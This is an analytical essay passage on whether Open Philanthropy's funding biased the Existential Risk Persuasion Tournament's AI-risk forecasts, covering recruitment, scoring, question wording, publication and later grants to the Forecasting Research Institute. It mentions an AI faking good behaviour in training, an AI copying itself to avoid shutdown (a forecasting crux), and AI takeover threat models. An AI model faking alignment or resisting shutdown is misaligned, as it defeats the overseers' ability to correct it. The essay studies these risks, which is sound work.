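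Yudkowsky calls Carlsmith's method a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", because anyone who splits an event into enough steps and gives each a middling probability will get a small number, however likely the event is. Carlsmith had raised the same worry in the report. His three-step version also came to about 5%, although he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps. The dates are a bigger problem for Yudkowsky, since Carlsmith had gone above 10% by May 2022 and Karnofsky was calling anything under 10% unreasonable by August, both before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by such concessions and compared them to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it goes down next week.

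Some of the replies to Yudkowsky agreed with much of what he said. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and "~10% utter AI ruin" were fair summaries of the foundation's outlook around 2020, but denied that it had set out to promote these views. The researcher recalled a staff member refusing to reveal an opinion because the foundation didn't want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs", and found this frustrating at the time. This is one person's memory, but it describes a precaution against the influence on grantees that critics of funder bias fear.

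Another respondent said that most of the foundation's AI safety money funded work that would matter most if AI came sooner and was more dangerous than Yudkowsky's summary implied. Staff thought grants could do the most good in those cases, so they could plan for them without believing them likely. The respondent added that most grantmakers also put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. Karnofsky similarly had thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and he had spent much of his time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained.

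Yudkowsky suspected that superforecasters, like other grantees, had told the funder what it wanted to hear. A respondent pointed out that the superforecasters had been far less worried than Open Philanthropy's staff and had expected much slower progress. In 2022, for instance, they predicted that the largest training run of 2030 would cost $100 million, while Cotra's report had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted more risk and faster progress.

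Yudkowsky answered that the foundation might secretly have wanted reassuring disagreement. He cited the worldviews contest, where he said all the prize money went to essays arguing for lower risk or later AGI. The respondent replied that one could as easily argue the reverse, that a funder wants forecasters more extreme than itself so that its own views look moderate. If a theory about a funder's hidden wishes can explain either result, the actual result doesn't support it. Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might simply have delivered "an honest terrible report".

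His complaint does weaken the assumption that Open Philanthropy wanted the highest risk estimates it could get. Karnofsky argued publicly against near-certain doom in *Success without dignity*, giving humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety barely grew. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post also recalled that the foundation had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest amount because of the signal a larger grant would send. If so, it was willing to pay for work on AI risk but wary of being associated with the people most alarmed about it.

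A funder like that would probably have been most comfortable with a forecast near its staff's own, perhaps 10% or 20%. A forecast of 90% would have vindicated an organisation it kept at arm's length, and 0.38% was a sign that it had overestimated the importance of one of its main causes. The low number was unwelcome, but it didn't threaten the whole programme. When Hadshar and FRI looked at how the superforecasters would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, AI still got the largest share.

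## How the forecasts were made and where they could have leaned

The funders' opinions about AI matter only if they influenced the forecasts. They would most likely have done so through the choice of participants, the background reading, the wording of the questions or the payments. Some of these probably did affect the forecasts, but in both directions, and the clearest upward influence was on the experts, who didn't make the 0.38% forecast.

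### Recruiting the two groups

In spring 2022 the organisers posted a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asking for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally. Participants had to give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and would earn between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. The notice included an endorsement from William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, who said taking part would do a lot of good.

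More than 500 people expressed interest. The organisers screened them for expertise, using publications and work history, and offered places to those they judged best qualified. The journal article on the tournament describes this screening, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the article with the 2023 working paper written by the AI model Claude. Nobody has vouched for the comparison, so its quotations are safer to rely on than its conclusions. The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier tournaments.

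Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) swap the group sizes, giving them as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Their own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. According to the journal article, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. If 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, the dropout rates were 19% and 51%, which match the rates that a reader of the working paper cited in a comment on FRI's announcement. With the sizes swapped, the rates would be 10% and 56%.

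Only about 30 of the 80 experts answered the AI questions as AI specialists. The others specialised in different risks or in existential risk generally. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that he didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. He thought the organisers had chosen experts for having a respectable publication on one of the risks. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so he could have missed some machine learning researchers. Still, an "AI expert" in the tournament wasn't necessarily someone who builds AI systems.

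### The stages and the payments

The tournament had 59 questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economics paper that uses the tournament's forecasts, participants first submitted their own answers. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Next they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants continued updating their forecasts through a fourth and final stage.

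Participants worked in teams but forecast as individuals, so nobody had to accept a team's number. Each published median is the middle forecast among participants of one type, across all the teams.

For dates up to 2030, the organisers could wait for the outcomes and pay forecasters for accuracy. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, and they also gave prizes for good written explanations. After the LTFF approved the plan, the stated aim of the persuasion payments changed to rewarding explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. As stated, that aim favours neither side.

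For reciprocal scoring, each forecaster gave a personal forecast and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the question about human extinction from AI by 2100. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats the penalty as the distance in percentage points between each prediction and the actual median of the group it was about.

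| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.12 + 1.00 = 1.12 |
| Ben | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.08 + 2.50 = 2.58 |
| Actual median | | 0.38% | 3% | |

Ana wins because she understands both groups better than Ben does. Her own forecast is 26 times the superforecasters' median, much further from it than Ben's, but that doesn't affect her score.

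The tournament's scoring was less open to bias than the version proposed that March, in which people earned money only for predicting another team's median and so had a reason to leave out an unusual opinion. In the tournament, someone who privately thought the risk was 20% could say so and still earn the full reward by predicting that others would say much less. The scoring gave nobody a direct reason to skew a forecast for 2100 in either direction or, apart from the prizes for explanations, to think hard about it.

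Extinction by 2030 is an exception. Forecasters paid for accuracy on that question can collect only if humanity survives, in which case the best answer was zero. The payments may therefore have pushed down the superforecasters' 2030 figure of 0.0001%. Astral Codex Ten considered this objection to the whole tournament and replied that most of the money rewarded things other than predicting extinction. That reply works for 2100, the date that matters in the argument about funders.

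### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the medians that Hadshar and FRI reported. "Experts" means AI specialists in the AI rows and specialists from all the risk areas in the last two rows.

| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
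| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 2 |

The totals are easy to confuse with the AI figures. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled the totals, 6% and 1%, as the AI extinction forecasts.

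As the deadline moves further away, the gap between the groups shrinks as a multiple but grows in percentage points, and by 2100 the percentage-point gap is wider for AI than for any other risk. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe this century at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. They put the chance of nuclear weapons causing extinction at 0.074%, only about a fifth of their figure for AI.

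FRI calculated a 95% confidence interval for each median by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the median many times from random resamples of the same forecasters. For extinction from any cause, the top of the interval was about twice the bottom for the superforecasters, three times for the domain experts and for experts forecasting outside their own field, and five times for the specialists in existential risk generally. Since the superforecasters' median was 1% and the domain experts' was 6%, the superforecasters' interval can't extend above about 2%, and the domain experts' can't extend below about 2%. The two intervals can overlap only slightly, if at all, so chance differences in who signed up are a poor explanation for the gap.

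These intervals cover only the uncertainty in each group's median forecast. They don't include each forecaster's own uncertainty or the chance that a whole group is wrong in the same way.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with money on offer for good arguments, neither side had materially shifted the other. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. If so few people moved, then the payments for persuasion, the mixing of the teams and any nudges from organisers or advisers during the summer can't have moved the medians far. Whatever made one group's forecasts high and the other's low was mostly there when people arrived, or came from the material they read before their first answer.

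The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower forecasts than everyone else. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, below the median for all superforecasters, but that group had only five people, so its median is unreliable. Good reciprocal scores seem to go with accuracy on short-range questions. If that also holds for questions about 2100, these results are a reason to trust the low forecasts.

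Hadshar and FRI give a good reason for caution, which is that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. The groups predicted the experts about equally well. The superforecasters are a small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert who shared the superforecasters' doubts would have found their answers easy to guess. Karger and colleagues found a similar error among strong believers in AI risk, who overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

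### Who signed up and who stayed

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance is a crude measure of involvement, since some people go once out of curiosity and others only read the movement's books. But the experts were clearly much closer to the funders' circle than the superforecasters were.

A rough calculation can limit how much this could have mattered. Nine percent of 89 superforecasters is eight people. If all eight gave forecasts above the median, removing them would move the median only four places down a ranking of 88. That would change the 0.38% very little unless the answers around it were unusually spread out.

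The experts' median of 3% is much more sensitive to removing people who had attended a meetup. If 42% of the 29 AI experts who gave extinction forecasts had attended one, that would be 12 people, though the share among AI specialists could be higher or lower than among all the experts. If all 12 forecasts were in the top half, removing them would move the median from the fifteenth-lowest forecast to the ninth-lowest, which could be far below 3%.

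This looks a lot like the selection that critics of Open Philanthropy describe. People with ties to the movement made up much of the group that gave the higher forecasts. But, as with Open Philanthropy's staff, they may have been worried about AI before they formed those ties. Comparing the AI experts who had attended meetups with those who hadn't would be a better test, though still a weak one with about 30 people.

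The forecasts on nuclear war are evidence against the simplest version of the critics' story, that the experts were repeating the movement's views. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. It was also more than five times Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1% in *The Precipice*, even though Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. If the experts had been following Ord's book, their forecast would have been lower. FRI also found that people who gave high forecasts for AI tended to give high forecasts for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the gap on AI seems to come from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

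A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested another reason the experts' forecasts might lean high. Joining a long forecasting tournament is normal for superforecasters but unusual for academics, so the academics who agreed to spend months debating existential risk may be more receptive to unusual ideas than their colleagues. The commenter proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. FRI acknowledges in an appendix to its paper that the people who signed up weren't representative of experts in their fields, but many readers who see the headline median will never see that caveat.

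The AI medians include forecasts from 88 of the 89 superforecasters, although only 72 finished every stage, so dropout affected the medians less than its rate suggests. Leaving early mainly reduced how much argument people heard before their last forecast.

The superforecasters who answered the survey after the tournament had a lower median forecast, 0.225%, than the full group of superforecasters. The 21 AI experts who answered had a median of 2%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. In both groups, the less worried people were more likely to reply.

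### What they read and how they had to answer

The organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were one in ten, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Their reading included Carlsmith's estimate, which is the only documented case of an opinion from inside Open Philanthropy entering the forecasting itself.

People's answers tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The most common figure on the list was 5%, so anchoring should have pulled low forecasts upwards. It may explain some of the experts' 3%, but the superforecasters still finished below 0.5%. One participant, whose own forecast was 22%, thought the list could also hold forecasts down. He suspected that many people took Ord's 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to look crazier than that.

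FRI's survey of the public shows how unstable these answers can be. When FRI asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, but when it asked for odds, the median was about one in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower. The two versions also included different examples of familiar probabilities, which may have caused some of the difference.

The tournament asked for percentages rather than odds. In a comment under the announcement, an FRI employee writing in a personal capacity said the team had been surprised by how much this choice can change people's answers. The employee thought it had probably influenced the participants less than it would the public, because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that even if switching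 to odds lowered the superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, it would transform the result.

Karger acknowledged in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers could be too high or too low. But if asking for percentages had an effect, it probably raised both medians. It can't explain why the superforecasters' number was so low, and it gives a risk skeptic reason to think even 0.38% is too high.

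The definition of extinction, with its limit of 5,000 survivors, pushed the forecasts down instead. Teams wrote about the difficulty of hunting down remote tribes and the two million inhabitants of the Sahara, and asked why an AI would bother. A forecaster could accept that AI might kill billions or take permanent control of the world and still put the chance of extinction close to zero. The tournament had no question about permanent disempowerment, the main subject of Carlsmith's report. Someone at FRI who wasn't there when the organisers set the questions guessed that they had preferred extinction and catastrophe because these are easier to define precisely. That is a sensible reason, and a funder hoping for alarming results would have wanted a question about disempowerment.

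Wording also changed the forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. For one question, the organisers made the philosopher Nick Bostrom the judge of whether artificial general intelligence existed, and the superforecasters gave it a 50% chance by 2060. In the later survey, the definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, and they gave that only a 13% chance by 2070. Fewer people answered the survey, but the main difference is the definition. People's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 depend on which kind of AI they have in mind.

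The funders intervened directly in one case. Hadshar and FRI disclose that the main tournament left out a question about catastrophe from pathogens because of "concerns among our funders about information hazards". An information hazard is knowledge that could help someone do harm, such as which engineered germs would kill the most people. FRI instead asked the question in the survey after the tournament and published the answers, which were 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones.

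They don't say which funders raised the concern. The incident has nothing to do with AI, and its open disclosure makes it a poor example of suppression. Still, it shows that donors could get a question removed from the main tournament, so they had some influence on its design.

### Complaints from the participants

Several participants were unimpressed by the debates. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined in, and that the discussion was barely better than an ordinary internet argument. A member of that group insisted that extinction couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw forecasters rate an event as more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and saw one predict that fewer than 100 people would ever be born in the future. Someone else thought the best discussions came in the later stages, after many people had stopped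 contributing.

The format seems to have tired people. A participant who commented on FRI's announcement spent about 90 minutes on one forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant wanted to set up calls because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion over too many questions. They asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more, but he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability.

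Careless answers probably had little effect on the medians. One superforecaster initially put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, and at least one person answered zero, but neither answer changes the median of 88 forecasts much. This is a good reason for FRI to have reported medians rather than averages.

Inattention is a bigger problem because it is likely to lower the forecasts. Someone who hasn't followed AI closely and skips the discussion will probably reason that predicted disasters seldom happen. McCluskey found that many superforecasters took the recent progress for another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did succeed with one, who thought it was a deep mystery how a machine could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematics of cause and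 effect, and the forecaster began to think the problem was solvable. If many superforecasters had similar objections that nobody answered, their forecast of 0.38% is lower than it would have been after a better debate.

Karger answered the complaints with a second study. FRI brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk and had them work through the disagreement for perhaps 50 to 100 hours each. One side put the chance of a disaster by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. Karger says they largely understood each other's arguments by the end but converged very little. Of the short-term questions they identified as likely to change their minds, even the best would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap by 2030. He told Rodriguez and Harris that critics could always ask for 1,000 hours, but that he saw no evidence this would bring agreement.

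This is a good reply to the idea that people disagree about AI only because they haven't talked enough. It is a weaker defence of the original tournament, because the 22 people had firm, carefully considered positions, whereas McCluskey was describing people who had hardly thought about the subject and who may be easier to persuade.

The same study suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. Both sides gave close to a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried side put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the skeptical side put it at 30%. If the tournament's superforecasters thought similarly, their low extinction forecast for 2100 doesn't mean they thought AI was safe.

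### The Unjournal's evaluation

The Unjournal (2024), which commissions public evaluations of research, released two evaluations, dated 29 July and 1 August, of FRI's working paper. *Deep Analysis*, which Claude wrote at The Unjournal's request, lists the main criticisms. The evaluators thought that the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly, that the paper lacked statistical inference and measures of dependence, and that its methods of combining forecasts were inappropriate. They also raised concerns about the definition of expertise, the effect of showing people earlier forecasts, the lack of training and the possibility that dropouts had biased the results.

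The objection to the intervals is correct if a reader treats them as a range for the true risk. The intervals may be too narrow even as a guide to the median, because ordinary bootstrapping wrongly treats people who share a team and a reading list as independent. The complaint about training is harder to assess, because the recruitment notice promised a training module that improved accuracy in a randomised trial.

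None of the criticisms implicates a funder. Most would apply to any survey about rare events, and the statistical ones make both medians less certain without biasing either upward or downward.

The researchers gave The Unjournal no written response, but in the later journal article they acknowledge a possible flaw in the design. They compare the tournament with the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In the tournament, people weren't necessarily anonymous after the first stage. The researchers write that this choice "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private. Public commitment would have kept the experts' forecasts high and the superforecasters' low, so it may help explain why the gap persisted. The article covers dropouts and the difficulty of estimating tiny probabilities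 in less detail than the working paper, though journals have length limits and the working paper ran to more than 700 pages.

### One report, two medians

The reply to the charge that funders favor forecasts of doom depends on the tournament having found that the risk from AI was low. Only one of its two main groups, the superforecasters, found that, and only for extinction. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe, which at today's population would mean roughly 800 million deaths or more, at about 2.1%. The AI experts put it at 12%, and the chance of extinction at about 3%.

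A funder who wanted alarming numbers could have taken them from the same report. The experts' 3% is close to Carlsmith's original estimate and to the 5% that critics of the AI Impacts survey thought exaggerated. Publishing the 0.38% beside it therefore did less to undercut such a funder's case than publishing the 0.38% alone would have. The gap between the two figures fits the critics' explanation that selection raised the experts' forecasts, since the experts had more ties to the movement, but it fits equally well with the defenders' explanation that people who have studied a danger may know more about it.

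Someone can reasonably prefer the superforecasters, but the tournament itself didn't settle which group to trust. The superforecasters have a record of accuracy and fewer ties to the movement, and what most likely skewed their forecasts, inattention and the strict definition of extinction, has nothing to do with pleasing a worried donor. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters might not know enough about the subject, that the experts might be biased, and that both groups might be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record since the tournament doesn't justify quoting one median and leaving out the other.

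## Publication, the prize and the later grants

FRI published its working paper on the tournament on 10 July 2023, just over eight months after the forecasters stopped updating their answers. Open Philanthropy very probably knew the results by then. In March 2023 it had recommended $150,000 for FRI to bring together forecasters "who disagree about the magnitude of AI existential risk", according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project*. The participants would include superforecasters and AI experts, the same two groups that had disagreed in the tournament, and a funder would hardly have approved this without asking how the tournament had turned out. This may also be the project Schukraft had in mind when he mentioned working with smart people who disagreed with the foundation.

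For about four months before publication, while there was still time to press for changes, FRI's largest documented donor almost certainly knew about the low forecast. The published paper still included the 0.38% figure. This is stronger evidence against suppression than any of the later grants, because a grant made after publication can't show what the funder would have done before it.

### Where the low figure appears

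The working paper ran to 754 pages, so many readers probably stopped at the abstract. The abstract ends with the question of why superforecasters were "so unmoved by experts' much higher estimates of AI extinction risk" and why the experts were just as unmoved by the superforecasters' lower ones. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the paper the same day on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers were the audience most likely to dislike the low forecast, and promised a series of posts on the findings. Hadshar's forum posts on AI give the superforecasters' and experts' medians side by side.

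FRI revised the paper in August. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cites a version dated 8 August 2023 and gives the same medians from it for extinction and catastrophe, so the revision did not change the headline figures. However, comparing public versions can't reveal changes made before 10 July, when a funder's objections would have mattered most.

The low figure is harder to find in the article that Karger and colleagues published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. Its abstract contains no percentages, only the statement that specialists "were more pessimistic", especially about AI in the long run. The title also changed, from one about "evidence" on existential risks to one about "subjective-probability forecasts" of them. A suspicious reader could see these changes as an attempt to hide the number.

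But the abstract also omits the experts' 3% and 12%, and the text that replaced the numbers is more critical of the worried participants than of the skeptics. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for confirmation of what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This counts against the idea that anyone toned down the article to please a worried funder.

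### Rights of review

Nothing published about the tournament or the later grants indicates that a funder could review FRI's papers or block their publication. This is only weak evidence that funders had no such power, since grant agreements are usually private. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have a seat on FRI's board either. Grantable, a site that compiles charity records, lists the officers and directors in FRI's 2024 tax filing as Tetlock, two full-time employees and three academics.

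A funder can have influence without a veto. Donors had already had the question about pathogens removed from the main tournament by raising a concern. In their study of the disagreement over AI, which Open Philanthropy paid for, Rosenberg and colleagues thank 26 people for comments on the report, including Holden Karnofsky. A comment from the co-founder of the organisation that funds the work is harder to ignore, although researchers routinely ask knowledgeable people to read drafts, and Karnofsky knew the arguments for worrying about AI as well as anyone. FRI hasn't published the comments or said which ones it accepted.

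### A prize for disagreeing

On 29 September 2023, less than three months after the paper appeared, Open Philanthropy awarded FRI a $75,000 prize, and Schukraft praised the tournament as a challenge to the foundation's views. The prize is the only payment that Open Philanthropy demonstrably made because of the paper. It was about 1% of what FRI was already due to receive, so FRI hardly depended on it. The praise was probably a bigger sacrifice for the foundation than the money, because critics could quote it.

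Schukraft awarded the prize separately from the AI Worldviews Contest but announced it in the same post as the contest's winners. The contest drew 135 submissions, six of which won a total of $225,000.

The two first prizes were worth $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one for arguing that financial markets showed investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. If investors expected either explosive growth or the end of the world, they would see less point in saving, and long-term interest rates would be higher than they were. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing a common argument for sudden disaster, in which people cite human evolution to predict that an AI's abilities will abruptly outrun its good behaviour.

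Smaller prizes went to David Wheaton, who put the default chance of an AI faking good behaviour in training below 1%, and to Michael Cohen, who argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from comparable past events. Alex Bates argued that multiplying single best guesses, as Carlsmith did, hides how many plausible combinations of guesses give a low risk.

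None of the titles suggests a case for more danger or earlier AGI. But the judges said they didn't endorse every conclusion and sometimes liked an entry for arguing crisply for something they rejected. They also thought another panel could reasonably have picked different winners. The prizes show that Open Philanthropy was willing to publicly reward people who argued well against its views, whether or not they had persuaded it.

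The contest money and FRI's prize also did little to balance the field. Together they add up to $300,000, less than a tenth of 1% of the $336 million that Müller and Spielkamp say Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research. A skeptic could win a prize for one essay, but someone who wanted a career studying AI risk had better prospects if they were worried about it. Critics' complaint about selection is therefore consistent with everything Schukraft announced.

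### Open Philanthropy's later grants to FRI

The dates in this table come mainly from Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"* and its pages for individual grants. Two awards have no published date, though their subjects suggest they came after the working paper.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Open Philanthropy's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $150,000 | Discussion between forecasters who disagree about AI risk | AI risk |
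| September 2023 | $75,000 | Prize for the tournament paper | Global catastrophic risks |
| November 2023 | $60,000 | Analysis of accuracy in large forecasting competitions | Forecasting |
| April 2024 | $125,000 | Red-line evaluations of AI systems | AI risk |
| October 2024 | $358,850 | Tripwire evaluations of AI systems | AI risk |
| February 2025 | $10,080,000 over three years | General support | Forecasting |
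| Not stated | $1,071,000 over two years | A panel of AI experts | AI risk |
| Not stated | $100,000 | A test of how well language models forecast | AI risk |

The March 2023 grant predates publication, so it can't be a reward or a punishment for publishing. Open Philanthropy recommended about $11.9 million for FRI after the paper came out, counting the undated awards. The general support was worth about $3.4 million a year, 60% more than the $2.1 million a year from the December 2022 grants. It also came ten months before the first three-year commitment ended, if that commitment began when Open Philanthropy made it.

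Most of this money was meant to support forecasting as a field. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes research on the methodological difficulties of forecasting existential risks, estimates of the risks themselves and a search for early warning signals. About 85% of the $11.9 million came from the foundation's forecasting programme, whose staff had no AI safety portfolio to defend.

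The grants from the AI risk programme look more like what a critic would expect. A red line is a capability that people think an AI system should never have, and a tripwire is one that should set off a planned response. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Red-line Evaluations* describes a three-month project to turn red lines into precise tests and forecast when AI systems would fail them. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations* describes similar work on tripwires. A funder pays for such tests only if it thinks dangerous capabilities might arrive. But a skeptic should welcome the tests too, because passing them is evidence that a system is safe.

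Open Philanthropy changed its description of the expert panel. It first described the panel as forecasting "the likelihood of potentially harmful AI capabilities", along with developmental benchmarks, and later as forecasting "developments in AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts, and other topics". The later version is a fairer way to ask experts about the future of a technology. Open Philanthropy hasn't explained the change, and FRI may simply have broadened its plans.

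FRI has had other supporters, including the LTFF and the donors already mentioned. Founders Pledge's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* revisits the charity's 2020 recommendation and still calls the research potentially "highly valuable". But none of these supporters is known to have given close to as much as Open Philanthropy, and FRI opens its reports on its next two AI studies by saying that the work would have been impossible without Open Philanthropy's support. Losing that support would have made FRI much smaller, so it had strong reasons to avoid offending the foundation.

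### Eight weeks of argument

The $150,000 project was evidently the adversarial collaboration that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. In April and May 2023, before the tournament's results were public, 22 people tried to work out why they disagreed about AI. FRI chose 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction below 1% and explained their forecasts well. FRI also wanted 11 "concerned" participants who would put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, it started with names suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists.

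They spent eight weeks reading, arguing on a forum and meeting in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views. According to the written report, each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, a wider range than Karger remembered. The median was 80 hours for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned participants. Existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

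| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of the public and political reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, so persuasion by the skeptics doesn't explain all of the fall from 25% to 20%. Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and as a group they ended almost exactly where they had begun.

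Open Philanthropy, which funded this study, also helped to choose the concerned participants and the skeptics' reading. FRI asked the skeptics to prepare by reading Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century*, which argues that AI could transform the world within decades, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government research agency. FRI had good reason to do this, since people had complained that the superforecasters never heard the best case for worry.

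After all the reading and 80 hours of work, the median skeptic's forecast had risen by only 0.02 percentage points, and Rosenberg and colleagues published that result with thanks to Open Philanthropy. This is stronger evidence against alteration than the tournament provides, because here the funder's views had a clear way to influence the forecasts.

The project's second aim was to find "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. FRI ranked them by how much a participant could expect to learn from the answer. Suppose someone puts existential catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, she would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it didn't, she would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent, but she learns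 something either way. By FRI's measure, she would expect to learn at least 5% to 10% as much from this answer as from being told whether the catastrophe occurs. At least half the people in each group had a question that informative.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by the one percentage point or so that Karger mentioned. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI behave as intended. The skeptics wanted to see lethal technology or an actual system seeking power, and theoretical arguments with many steps did little to persuade them. Each group also thought it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. That is sensible if you trust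 your peers' reasoning, but it also makes a group's views less likely to change.

Some of the skeptics objected to being called unconcerned. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

FRI released the study in March 2024 with a forum post, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, followed in *Risk Analysis*. The study's 22 participants were picked for their strong disagreement, so the results can't show how much a typical expert or superforecaster would change their beliefs.

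### Better questions about AI

FRI's other funded study was about the questions that forecasters answer. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to forecast the chance of AI extinction by 2100, then to name plausible earlier events that would significantly change that forecast. They wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight skeptical superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own forecast of extinction.

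McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, FRI's were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally informative. The top question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding badly, was worth about 6% of a perfect answer, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

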